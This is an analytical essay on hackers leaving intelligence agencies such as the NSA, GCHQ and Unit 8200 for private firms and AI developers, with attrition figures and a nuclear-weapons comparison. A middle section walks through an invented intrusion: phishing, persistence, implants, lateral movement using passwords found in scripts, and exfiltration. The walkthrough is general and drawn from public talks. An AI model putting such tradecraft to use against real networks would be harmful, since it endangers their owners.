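# Migration of Former Intelligence-Agency Hackers into Private Firms and AI Developers

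## Who the agency hackers are and what they know that others do not

Signals-intelligence agencies are government bodies that collect intelligence from communications and computer systems. The larger ones employ people to break into the computers of foreign governments, companies and armed groups. An "agency hacker" is anyone who has done that work for an intelligence agency or built the tools for it.

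Agency hackers have long left for private jobs. Some start security companies or write attack software for government contractors, and some have gone to work for foreign governments. More recently, some have joined the companies that develop AI models and the organizations that test them. They have to leave the agency's documents and software behind, but they keep their training. It is hard to tell whether these moves have narrowed the gap between what agencies and private experts know about hacking, because the agencies keep what they know secret.

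### The agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA), at Fort Meade in Maryland, is the largest of them. Its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), dates from the early 1990s. According to The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*, TAO grew from several hundred people to more than 2,000 before the NSA renamed it Computer Network Operations about a decade ago. The name changed during NSA21, a reorganisation that began in 2016 and moved offensive work into broader directorates instead of keeping TAO as a separate office. In 2026 new leadership partly reversed the reorganisation and restored the old name, according to The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*.

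The Record is a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future, and much of its reporting on TAO relies on anonymous former employees. The NSA keeps the unit's current headcount secret. Only some of a staff of 2,000 would be operators, the agency hackers certified to carry out live intrusions. Operators work with developers, who write the tools, and analysts, who interpret the data that comes back.

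Britain's counterpart is GCHQ. It had the equivalent of 7,549 full-time staff in March 2024, nearly 400 more than a year before, according to the *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), a group of parliamentarians that oversees the British agencies. GCHQ has been running a project to expand its "computer network exploitation", the official term for breaking into computers to gather intelligence. The project met all five of its milestones in 2023/24. The published report does not give the number of staff who do this work, and it blacks out the share assigned to a group of missions that includes offensive cyber.

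The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is smaller and has grown faster. Its workforce nearly doubled, to over 4,000 in mid-2025, after the government raised its funding by a record 10 billion Australian dollars in 2022, the Cootamundra Herald reported. ASD (2025) described two uses of its offensive operations in the year to June 2025: supporting the Australian military and attacking the online infrastructure of foreign cybercriminals. The agency also defends Australian networks, and in its corporate plan for 2026–27 it calls itself both "poacher" and "gamekeeper". The NSA has the same double role. Before Rob Joyce became chief of TAO in 2013, he was deputy head of the NSA directorate that protected the government's most sensitive systems, according to his USENIX conference biography, *Rob Joyce*. Veterans of these agencies may therefore know how to both run and stop intrusions.

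### Careers and conscripts

Joyce had spent more than 25 years at the NSA by the time of that biography. Recruits to the American and British agencies traditionally join as civil servants or military personnel, and many stay for decades. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, instead fills most of its posts with conscripts who arrive at about 18 and leave a few years later.

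*The Israeli Unit 8200* (Cordey, 2019) describes the unit using public sources, many of them interviews with its alumni. Cordey estimates that it has 5,000 to 10,000 members, about 5,000 of them on active duty at any time. Scouts look for candidates while they are still at school. After the ordinary draft tests, promising candidates face a further half-day of interviews and simulations. Young soldiers from the unit conduct the interviews, looking for their own replacements. Training lasts around six months, at 12 to 18 hours a day. In one type of exercise, a team writes software to decrypt an enemy transmission, analyses its contents, and recommends what to do about it.

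By Cordey's figures, members of the unit serve about four years on average, and about a quarter leave each year. With 5,000 members, that is some 1,250 people a year. The number of new ex-hackers can't be higher than this and is probably well below it, since the unit also employs translators and people who monitor foreign media. The length of service is also uncertain. Matania (2022), in *Behind Mandatory Service in Israel*, gives the standard term as 32 months for men and 24 for women, while AFCEA's *Israel’s Four Factors for Successful Cyber Recruitment* gives the requirement for cyber soldiers as at least twice the usual term, which would be about five years. On either figure, most of them leave by their mid-twenties.

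Conscription gives the army access to nearly everyone with technical talent before they have chosen a profession, and at a conscript's wage. Career agencies have trouble hiring such people. GCHQ hired 774 people in 2023/24 against an original target of 1,131, and ASD admits that specialists are hard to recruit because everyone else wants them too. Matania argues that some of the army's cyber training exists nowhere outside the military. Soldiers who carry out cyber operations work alongside the engineers who build their tools, so each group learns a good deal about the other's job.

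SecurityWeek's *From IDF to Inc* reports that Unit 8200 puts a fresh group of trained people on the job market every year. Its claim that people join the NSA or GCHQ for life holds up less well. TAO has had higher turnover than the rest of the NSA, according to The Record, and in 2026 the agency invited former members to a reunion in the hope of winning some of them back. Still, American operators choose when to resign, at whatever age, whereas Israeli conscripts leave because their term is up.

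Most veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 return to it as reservists for up to three weeks a year until their early forties, and Cordey notes that this lets them keep up with the technology their successors have developed. Americans who resign have no such link, so a veteran who founded a security company in Tel Aviv may have seen the unit's current work much more recently than a former TAO operator of the same age has seen the NSA's.

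### One intrusion from start to finish

In January 2016, Joyce gave a rare public talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference about how TAO works. He divided an intrusion into six stages, which the security writer Bruce Schneier listed in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and finally collecting the data, getting it out and using it. An invented case shows what each stage involves.

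Suppose a government wants to know which missile parts a foreign manufacturer is buying. The government sets that priority, and the agency chooses a target that could hold the answer, here the company's purchasing department. The agency then begins reconnaissance. In The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce said that TAO's staff work out who the key people are, which email accounts matter and how far the network extends, then keep watching until they find a weak point. The weak point might be an employee who works from home or a heating controller connected to the office network. Joyce said that in many cases TAO knows a network better than the people who designed and run it.

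To get in, the agency emails the purchasing manager an attachment containing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make a system do what the attacker wants. The manager opens it. If the software's maker has already issued a fix for the flaw, the exploit works only on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. On a modern phone, an attacker may need one exploit to run code inside the web browser, another to escape the restrictions that the operating system places on the browser, and a third to take over the operating system itself. Exploits used in sequence to take full control of a device are called an exploit chain.

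Agencies rely on zero-days less than outsiders tend to assume, according to Joyce. He told the conference that patience and focus are usually enough to get into large corporate networks, and that there are easier and less risky ways in than zero-days, such as known flaws that nobody has patched. He also said that the NSA held very few zero-day exploits. An intelligence official has reasons to say that in public whether or not it is true, but his point about corporate networks is plausible, and it covers most of the world's networks. Zero-days matter more against harder targets. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and that TAO helped to create, used four, according to Cordey.

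At the manufacturer, the operator's first foothold may disappear when the manager restarts the laptop. The operator therefore sets the agency's software to start whenever the laptop does, or hides it inside another application, a step called persistence. The operator then installs other tools, including an implant, which is a program that stays on the laptop, receives instructions and sends back data.

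The manager's laptop probably does not hold the purchasing records. eWeek reported from the same talk that the point of entry is rarely where the information is, so the attacker has to move from one machine to another across the network. Joyce said his people often found administrators' passwords in scripts. With one of those, the operator can log in to the purchasing server like a legitimate user. The operator copies the records and sends them out through computers that do not lead back to the agency, and analysts at home search them for purchases of missile parts.

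Somebody at the company could notice the intrusion at any of these stages. Joyce advised defenders to look out for an account that opens data it has never touched, as the operator has made the administrator's account do. Tradecraft is the set of methods for planning, carrying out, hiding and sustaining an intrusion. It includes judging how much data to take in one night, or when to give up and leave.

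### The gap and its five parts

The gap between what agencies know about hacking and what private experts know has five parts: skill, methods, tools, organisation, and knowledge of targets and results.

Skill here means what a person can do unaided. The best public indication of how much skill an agency requires is the time it takes to certify operators at TAO. Current and former hackers told The Record that this can take more than a year. Certification is only the baseline for operating independently. One former member was sure that certifying a second time would be quicker, which suggests that people keep much of the skill after they leave. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and find hard to write down.

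Methods are easier to write down, and an outline of TAO's has been public since Joyce's talk. Schneier found nothing in it really surprising. But the outline leaves a lot out. Anyone who heard Joyce knows that a building's heating and ventilation system can offer a way in, but it takes much more to know which controllers to try and how to get from one to a file server without setting off an alarm.

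Tools are the software itself. TAO builds its own implants, fitted to particular targets. Such software is important enough that Australian law lists protecting ASD's specialised tools among the agency's functions. The best-known example is an exploit called EternalBlue. About a decade ago, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered stolen TAO techniques for sale online. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread to 200,000 organisations in 150 countries.

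Organisation lets many people run many intrusions at once. In NSA's *The ROC* (2006), an internal article leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, staff of TAO's Remote Operations Center described working round the clock with partner sites in Texas, Hawaii and Georgia. They also maintained the covert infrastructure, the computers that stand between the agency and its targets. The center was part of a large expansion. In another internal NSA article, staff expected the new facility to begin opening in the summer of 2005, and NSA planners wrote of increasing the number of active implants from an average of 100–150 to thousands managed at once. These were plans, and an internal pitch for more floor space is not a neutral source. But even the starting figure implies shifts, handovers and someone to keep track of it all.

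Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, draws on much more than hacking. According to the UK government, it combines GCHQ's intelligence with the Ministry of Defence's operational planning, science from the ministry's research laboratory, and agents and clandestine technology from MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Its recruitment page says it wants planners and intelligence analysts as well as people who can code. A private company that hired all of the force's coders would still lack agents who could, for example, carry a memory stick into a guarded site.

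Knowledge of targets and results covers what is inside particular foreign networks, which operations worked there, and which ones the victim never noticed. The National Cyber Force does not publicly confirm what happens in its operations, partly because doing so could help adversaries build better defences. It adds that a target may not realise that the force is causing its technical trouble. The force may then be the only party that knows an attack took place. Private researchers mostly see the intrusions that somebody caught, so they have a skewed sample of how good attackers are, whereas the agencies can at least learn from their own successes.

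### Why the parts move separately

A leak can close the gap in tools overnight without closing the others. The people behind WannaCry had an NSA exploit but not TAO's operators or its maps of foreign networks. A leaked exploit also loses value once the software's maker issues a fix, because it then works only against users who have not installed the fix, and their number shrinks over time.

A former operator brings skill and some methods to a new employer but cannot lawfully bring the tools or any classified knowledge of targets. The operator's memory of a given network goes out of date as its owners replace equipment, but the habit of mapping a network before touching it remains useful.

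Organisation depends least on any one person. After the NSA21 reorganisation, the agency still had developers and operators, but a former employee told The Record that the change had separated the two groups just as they were moving closer together. Other former staff expect that reuniting them will speed up operations. If they are right, TAO was less capable for some years even though its people had forgotten nothing. The gap between an agency and private experts can therefore narrow because the experts learn more or because the agency gets worse at using what it has.

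Private experts may therefore have caught up with the agencies in some areas but not in others. A security company might match an agency in skill, surpass it in some tools and know almost nothing about what the agency has achieved inside foreign networks.

### Why it matters for AI

Cyber uplift is the extra hacking ability that an AI model gives its user. Evaluators measure it against a baseline of what the user could do without the model, so it depends on who the user is. If a model can find a company's unpatched server, break in and reach its files within an hour, the uplift for an untrained student is enormous. A certified operator could do the same without help, and would gain only if the model made it possible to run fifty such intrusions at once, which is a gain in organisation more than in skill.

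An evaluator can find the baseline for students by recruiting some and watching them try, but a good part of the baseline for the best state attackers is secret. An evaluator who has seen only private work could therefore mistake something that agencies did routinely twenty years ago for a new danger. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a test might give full marks for getting in without measuring whether the model could stay hidden for six months, which may be what separates a good operator from an average one.

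Governments can draw on their intelligence agencies for help with this, as Britain has to some degree. The ISC records that GCHQ helped plan the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and that an MI6 technology programme gave expertise and research money to the government's AI Taskforce, which assessed the risks and opportunities of AI. The committee describes general support and does not say whether any GCHQ hackers helped design a test.

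An AI developer cannot demand help from an agency's staff, but it can hire former staff. A former operator can recognise when a test network behaves unlike any real one. If that judgement is based on a classified operation, the operator may not be free to explain it to colleagues, who then have to decide how far to trust it.

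## What a hacker can take to a new employer

A former operator who can tell that a test network looks wrong, but struggles to say how, is using tacit knowledge. Sociologists of science have long asked how much of this knowledge moves with people when they change jobs. One of the most detailed attempts to answer that question is a study of nuclear weapons design, another secret field, by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They wanted to know whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons, so they had to work out what designers know that is not in the documents.

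### What bomb designers could not write down

Explicit knowledge fits into words or symbols, so anyone can copy it. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, reproduces a definition of tacit knowledge that leaves open whether anyone could ever write it down. If explicit knowledge were enough to build a bomb, a country with the plans and the plutonium could do it by following the instructions.

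MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a recruit needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Younger designers learned by working beside older ones, and one designer who tried to set down the craft in a classified textbook found he couldn't. Most designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, though they had some reason to deny it.

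The Soviet Union had documents from the American atomic bomb project but not the people who had worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the first plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. The team's leader asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory but ended up needing many times that number.

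Britain's atomic bomb project is the closest parallel to agency hackers changing jobs, because more than twenty members of the British mission had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, so they helped to compile a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British bomb took five years. By early 1952 more than 1,000 staff were working on the weapon alone, and the team was using adhesive tape to fill gaps in the explosive charges.

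Yet a single newcomer could make a great difference. The Los Alamos physicists had struggled with implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core from all sides, because it was as much a problem of fluid flow as of nuclear physics. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow, joined them, and they reportedly got most of the simple intuitions that helped them understand implosion from talking to him. Taylor could contribute this on his own because Los Alamos already had an organisation in place.

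MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to push their argument too far. People who know that a task is possible waste less effort on it. People can learn some of the same skills in related trades, such as nuclear power. And a crude bomb may take less skill than governments have used. All three reasons apply more strongly to hacking. Leaks have shown private experts what agencies can do, many people test corporate networks for a living, and crude attacks often work. Hackers also don't need to make plutonium, which took up much of the bomb programmes' time and staff.

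The biggest difference between hacking and nuclear weapons work is how much people can practise. Nuclear tests were few and expensive, whereas a hacker can run an exploit against a phone on the desk a hundred times in a day. Outsiders ought to be able to rebuild that tacit knowledge fairly quickly. It is much harder to practise staying inside a foreign ministry's network for a year without its staff noticing. A company can hire people to attack its own network, but such tests usually last weeks. If the nuclear comparison holds at all, agencies should keep their lead longest in avoiding detection.

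### Organisation, or people for hire

Rebecca Slayton disagreed with most scholars of cyber conflict, who think that attackers have the advantage. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Slayton, 2017), she argued that one can judge the balance only for specific organisational skills and technologies. In a companion policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017), she added that attack and defence need similar skills, and that both get easier as an organisation gets better at managing complex technology. She concluded from the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, her test case, that any advantage to the attacker shrinks when the target is physical equipment.

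Bruce Schneier has long held that attack is easier than defence on the internet, but in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017) he accepted Slayton's point that a government operation involves much more than finding and exploiting a flaw. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether attack is easier. Slayton's argument implies that an attacker can move into defence without starting again. But if ability depends on how an organisation handles complexity, a good hacker will achieve less at a badly run company.

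More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, an essay based on his book *No Shortcuts*, Max Smeets (2022), a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that most observers underestimate what an effective one requires. He divides the requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. He puts people first, and includes not only hackers but also linguists, lawyers, strategists, and "targeteers", who nominate targets and estimate the harm to bystanders.

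In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets explained the difficulty of targeted hacking by comparing two thefts. Anyone with a hammer can walk down a dark street, smash the window of a parked car and take a handbag. To take one particular handbag from one particular moving car at 2 p.m., the thief has to know the route, get close and be sure the hammer will work first time. Agencies usually have a specific target, as in the second theft. A hacker who leaves an agency takes the skill of breaking in and some knowledge of the planning, but not the colleagues who gathered the intelligence on the target.

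In *Countering cyber proliferation*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021) studied companies that sell governments access to a target's phone or network as a service. The report sorts what these companies offer into five "pillars": exploits, malware, the servers that control it, the management of operations, and training and support. Slayton and Smeets regard management and training as slow to build, yet such companies offer both. Their customers and uses vary widely. *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) describes capabilities that range from long disruptions of physical infrastructure to malware aimed at journalists.

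The disagreement is partly about what a buyer ends up with. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the phone spyware Pegasus, trains its customers and sends engineers to help them on site. It says that customers choose the targets and run the operations themselves. Some customers pay for renewable licences, so a government that stops paying presumably loses access, without necessarily having learned how to build such a tool itself. But DeSombre and colleagues warn that transfers can also leave behind knowledge and training, which recipients can use to adapt or extend what they bought. On that view, people and training spread hacking ability at least as much as the software does.

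None of these writers fully argues that migration has narrowed the gap, but one can assemble the argument from four premises in their work: skilled people leave the agencies, they take their skills with them, those skills stay current, and their new employers can use them.

### Skilled people leave

Staff do leave intelligence agencies, but it is unclear which ones. If hacking is at all like bomb design, an agency with thousands of staff may depend on the judgement of a few dozen people. The agency would try hardest to keep those people, so a thousand departures might include hardly any of them. But they might also get the best outside offers and leave first. Counting departures can't show which is happening, because a translator and an exploit developer each count as one.

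Smeets told Hear This Idea that some military commands may operate only in wartime, so their hackers spend most of their time training. He thinks these commands struggle to retain talent. Close ties to an intelligence service give hackers real work every day and a reason to stay, and no private employer can lawfully offer the same work. This suggests that the NSA and GCHQ retain good operators better than a typical cyber command does.

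### Their skill travels with them

The objection from organisation applies most directly here, because what looks like one person's skill may belong to the team. An operator who never had to build a tool, rent a server or read a stolen document in Farsi will need others to do those jobs at a new employer. Britain's bomb programme had this problem even with more than twenty veterans. But a team can also move together, and it brings much more of its division of labour than a lone recruit can. In Project Raven, for example, American contractors supplied the United Arab Emirates with a whole group of former intelligence staff.

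The law also limits what former intelligence hackers can share with a new employer. Americans who get access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. They may not pass classified information to anyone without clearance, whether it is written down or remembered. Intelligence staff must also submit what they write about their work to the agency for pre-publication review, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a memoir of the Vietnam War without review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not argued in the case that the book revealed anything classified. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is broader, making it a crime for present or former members of the intelligence services to disclose, without authority, any information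 about intelligence that they got through the job, and prosecutors do not have to prove harm.

Secrecy rules work best on specific information that a reviewer can identify. Suppose an operator once got into a foreign ministry through a badly configured printer. She would break the law by telling a new colleague about it, but she would disclose nothing by checking the printers first when a bank hires her to test its network. No reviewer could have removed that habit when she left the agency, and many people who never worked for one also check printers.

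What a hacker can take to a new employer is less clear when the method is classified. If a former agency hacker writes a tool that hides in printers the way her old agency's tool did, she may be disclosing a secret. Her new employer's lawyers may be unable to advise her, because she would have to explain the method to them. She can ask the agency and wait for an answer, or drop the idea.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a former agency hacker to teach her colleagues. Bomb designers passed on their judgement by going through real designs and test results together, but a hacker who may not describe any real operation has to teach from public or invented cases. A company can therefore hire a very skilled hacker and find that her colleagues learn little from her.

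### The skill stays current

Knowledge of a particular flaw goes out of date fastest. Smeets reports that medium-severity flaws in web applications take just over a month to fix on average. Makers of industrial control systems take about 150 days, and their customers can be slow to install the fix. These periods start only when the maker learns of the flaw. Knowledge of a zero-day that nobody else has found can stay useful much longer, but secrecy agreements cover that kind of knowledge most clearly, so a departing hacker is least free to use it.

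Knowledge of how a particular operating system defends itself lasts longer, perhaps until the maker redesigns the defences. Judgement about people and organisations stays useful longest. Joyce's staff kept finding passwords in scripts more because administrators were busy than because of any version of Windows, so a hacker who learned to look for them in 2010 should still find the habit useful.

But judgement fades too when people stop using it. Smeets told Hear This Idea that even if everyone in a skilled unit stayed, one could not assume they could repeat the same operation ten years later. People may also fail to notice the loss, as a former operator might after five years managing a sales team. When the United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, weapons designers had to rely on their computer models, and some of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence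 in the models rose during the pause. A later underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

Methods can also become less effective once targets know about them. Smeets compares a hacker to a magician, whose new trick fools an audience until people learn how it works. Engineers at Iran's enrichment plant at first blamed accidents for the failures Stuxnet caused, but next time they will suspect sabotage.

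How current a former agency hacker's skills are depends on what the person has done since leaving. Someone who writes exploits for a contractor practises every day on the newest software and may well overtake former colleagues, while an executive does not get that practice. An employer can therefore judge a veteran better by the date of departure and the jobs held since than by the name of the agency.

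### New employers can use it

A former agency hacker may find that a new employer lacks the data and training facilities they used at the agency. Smeets notes that GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by the engineers and administrators who run networks around the world, because those people have access to much else. No start-up has such a database or could lawfully build one. In the podcast, Smeets also put the US Army's investment in a cyber range, a simulated network for practice and testing, at a billion dollars, compared with a few million for many European ranges.

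Some of what an agency teaches may also be more than a company needs. According to American University's review of *No Shortcuts*, Smeets argues that states under tight legal constraints favour operations aimed at one target. These operations require custom tools, close knowledge of the target's systems and care to avoid harming anyone else. A criminal gang that will take money from any victim has little use for such precision.

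Still, an employer can often do without the agency's facilities. Smeets reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. An experienced American security engineer can earn more than that in a year. If Slayton is right that attack and defence need similar skills, a company that protects networks can use most of what an attacker knows without breaking into anything. An employer seems able to manage without the agency for defensive work and for writing exploits, but less so for long secret operations, which would require targets, analysts and a government's permission.

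When DeSombre and colleagues examined data from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, it listed 129 that attackers had used since 2014. Researchers had publicly tied 72 of them to a particular group. Private companies accounted for 14, more than any single state. The list contains only exploits that somebody caught, and the NSA may get caught less often than a spyware company's customers. The list also does not show who wrote the exploits. Former members of Israeli intelligence founded NSO Group, one of the companies, but NSO reportedly buys flaws from outside researchers as well as finding its own.

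### Other ways private experts could have caught up

Even if all four premises hold, the gap narrows only if private experts learn faster than the agencies do. If it has narrowed, migration may not be the reason.

Open research is the most obvious alternative source of hacking knowledge. Researchers publish flaws and attack methods in papers, blog posts and conference talks, and anyone can study them. DeSombre and colleagues describe a Russian security company, under the cover name ENFER, that reportedly developed ways to intercept phone traffic and plant malware through SS7, the system that phone networks use to route calls. ENFER started from research that others had presented publicly, then built on what it had learned while checking a Russian phone company's defences. The account depends heavily on unnamed sources, but it describes nothing that would have required a veteran of a Western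 agency.

Private firms can also learn an agency's methods without hiring its former staff, by studying intrusions they catch. ENFER allegedly took apart malware that Russian researchers linked to one of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), then reused the exploit that had delivered it. A hacking group that US officials link to a Chinese contractor was using a version of an apparent NSA tool in early 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published that tool. DeSombre and colleagues suggest that the contractor captured it during an attack.

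Hacking contests and bug bounties reward people whatever their background, which gives those outside intelligence agencies a reason to practise. At Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007, researchers win money by breaking into fully updated browsers, phones and other products. Bug bounties are payments that companies make to outsiders who report flaws in their software. AI models are the newest competition for agency hackers, since they can help people hack without an agency hacker's guidance.

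Agencies also may not deserve all the credit for their hackers' skills. Smeets told Hear This Idea that some of the best hackers learned partly by playing with computers as children and going to hacker camps, long before they thought of hacking as a career. If an agency recruits such people at 18 or 22, they already have some of the skill they later take to a company. The agency may have added a lot to it or only a little.

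### How to tell migration from its rivals

The explanations predict different patterns. If contests and bounties were the main cause, private experts should have gained most in finding flaws and writing exploits, because there are no prizes for staying hidden in a network for a year. Migration should also improve methods and organisation, most of all at companies that hired operators. Open research should raise ability wherever people can read it, including in countries with no large agency to supply veterans. If AI is responsible, the gains should come late, and everyone using the same models should benefit, whether or not they employ a veteran.

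Timing is a better test of what veterans contribute than a comparison between companies with and without them, because rich and ambitious companies can afford to hire former operators and might have done well anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a company's work changed soon after the veterans arrived, in the areas they knew, while similar companies stayed the same. It would be stronger still if the work got worse when they left.

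Particular methods can also be evidence of migration. Suppose an agency document becomes public and describes an unusual way of hiding an implant. If a company with veterans from that agency had used the method years earlier, when nobody had published it or caught it in the wild, the veterans most likely brought it with them. If the company used it only after a conference talk or a leak had described it, it could have learned the method without them. Investigators would still have to rule out independent discovery, since two good hackers with the same problem may well find the same answer.

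Even these tests would not completely separate the causes, because veterans also contribute to the rival ones. They give conference talks, design contest problems, and publish work that AI models learn from. A student who learns from a former operator's public lecture counts as evidence for open research, although the lecture would not exist if the operator had stayed at the agency.

Researchers could measure how much an agency itself adds to a hacker's ability by comparing Israelis who only just passed Unit 8200's selection with those who only just failed. The two groups should have had similar talent at 18, so a large difference in their hacking ability at 30 would be good evidence that service in the unit caused it. The army would first have to release its selection records.

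## How many leave the agencies, and how many return

Agencies rarely publish how many hackers they lose. The best public figures are for the NSA, and most come from its spokesmen or anonymous officials. Few of these figures separate hackers from other employees.

### What the attrition figures count

In early 2017 an NSA spokesman told Reuters that the share of staff leaving the agency each year had risen steadily since 2009 to a little under 6% of roughly 36,000 employees, according to The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017). That is about 2,100 people a year, most of whom would not have been hackers, since the NSA also employs translators, mathematicians and administrative staff.

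Current and former officials told the Washington Post, for a January 2018 story, that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. The Virginia Gazette reprinted the story as *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization*. The agency put attrition at 5.6% among staff in science, technology and mathematics, and at 8 or 9% among hackers and the people who run its round-the-clock watch centre. Those rates are low for the technology industry.

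*The NSA's Brain Drain Has a Silver Lining*, a 2023 Defense One essay by Evan Rosenfield, who spent almost a decade in US intelligence, reports a steeper rise in attrition, from under 2% in 2015 to over 6% in 2016 and 8% two years later. But the 2% covers only voluntary departures, and the 8% matches the NSA's figure to the Post for hackers and watch-centre staff, not the whole agency. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in what was measured.

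The rates are also hard to interpret because some of the people counted as leavers are retiring, not changing jobs. In 2018 officials attributed part of the outflow to people hired during a boom in the 1980s. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, said in October 2026 that half of the government's national security workforce was over 50 and that 13.5% could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

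The NSA lost about 2,100 people, or 8% of its workforce, in 2025 as the Trump administration was shrinking the federal government, according to The Record. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) puts the loss at around 2,000, including those who were dismissed, left voluntarily, or agreed to leave early in exchange for pay over a set period. Nextgov also cites a 2024 document, hosted by the State of Maryland, that gives the NSA around 39,000 civilian and military employees. A loss of 2,100 would be only 5.4% of that total. The 8% figure implies a workforce of about 26,000, so it may cover only civilians.

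Nextgov calls the 2025 reduction historic, although about 2,100 people would also have left in an ordinary year at the 2017 rate. The most likely explanation is that the NSA used to replace the people it lost and mostly didn't in 2025. The 2,100 may therefore be the net fall in headcount, in which case more than 2,100 people left.

The Cipher Brief's *How Alumni Engagement Can Help America's Cyber Agencies Address Talent Gaps*, an opinion piece, estimates that more than 10,000 people who have not retired used to work for the NSA, for Cyber Command (the US military's command for cyber operations) or for CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. The piece gives no method, but the number is plausible, because at 2,100 leavers a year the NSA alone would produce that many in about a decade, even if half of those leaving retired. The estimate doesn't show how many people have ever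 run an intrusion, since CISA's job is defence and one of the piece's examples of an alumnus is a mathematician who now works on cryptography at a university.

### How many hackers leave TAO

The Record reports that TAO has higher turnover than the rest of the NSA because of the pace of its operations, and that the 2025 cuts made it worse. But a former official in the same article puts the number who left TAO in the "low dozens".

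If TAO still has about 2,000 people, its size a decade ago, an 8% loss like that of the agency as a whole would be 160 people. Thirty leavers would be 1.5%. They would be 8% only if the unit had shrunk to fewer than 400 people.

The former official may have been guessing, or counting only operators. TAO may also have been partly shielded from the cuts. A source told Matishak of The Record that the agency had focused the cuts on senior staff near the end of their careers so that it could keep recent hires. The Record also reported that the NSA could refuse requests to resign or retire early on national security grounds, although Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was pressing agencies to accept as many as possible.

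The two statements could also both be true if "turnover" includes people who move to another NSA office and military staff who go on to their next posting. TAO would then often be short of experience even though few people were leaving the government, and private employers would gain little.

People inside the NSA have disagreed about whether attrition was rising. At a gathering of the agency's hacking division in 2016, someone raised the loss of talent with Mike Rogers, then the NSA's director. Rogers denied that attrition had increased and told the staff to stop complaining, according to several people who described the exchange to the Post. A low average rate can also hide heavy losses in one team. A former employee said that people at the NSA tended to quit in groups. The founder of Enveil, a data-security company, left the agency in 2016 and by early 2018 had more than ten other former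 NSA staff working for her.

### How many people outside hold current knowledge

The number who leave each year does not show how many people outside know how the unit works now, because those who left earlier still know something too. A rough estimate is possible if knowledge goes out of date at a steady rate. Its half-life is the time it takes to lose half its value. If the same number of people leave every year, the pool of current knowledge outside grows until new leavers add only as much as ageing takes away. The size of the pool is then:

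people with current knowledge = yearly leavers × half-life ÷ 0.693

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts a half-life into an average lifetime. A three-year half-life gives an average lifetime of about 4.3 years, so thirty leavers a year produce a pool of about 130. People count for less the longer ago they left, so the 130 is not a headcount. Someone who left this week counts as one person, someone who left three years ago as half a person, and someone who left six years ago as a quarter.

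The table uses 30, 120 and 160 as possible numbers of leavers. The first is one reading of "low dozens", and the other two are 6% and 8% of a unit of 2,000.

| Leavers a year | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 3 years | Half-life of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43 | 130 | 430 |
| 120 | 170 | 520 | 1,730 |
| 160 | 230 | 690 | 2,310 |

Nearly every input is an assumption. Nobody has measured the half-life, and the formula uses one number for both exploits that expire within months and judgement that may last for decades. The figure for the unit's size is ten years out of date. The 6% and 8% are rates for the whole NSA, and the thirty comes from one unusual year. The formula also counts everyone in TAO as a hacker, treats leavers as knowing as much as the people who stay, and leaves out anyone who later returns.

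With a three-year half-life, even the table's highest estimate is less than a tenth of The Cipher Brief's figure of 10,000 alumni, so most of those alumni can't know much about how TAO works today. The estimates depend as much on the half-life as on the number of leavers. The pool would be at most a couple of hundred people for methods that go stale within a year, but it could be over 2,000 for lasting judgement.

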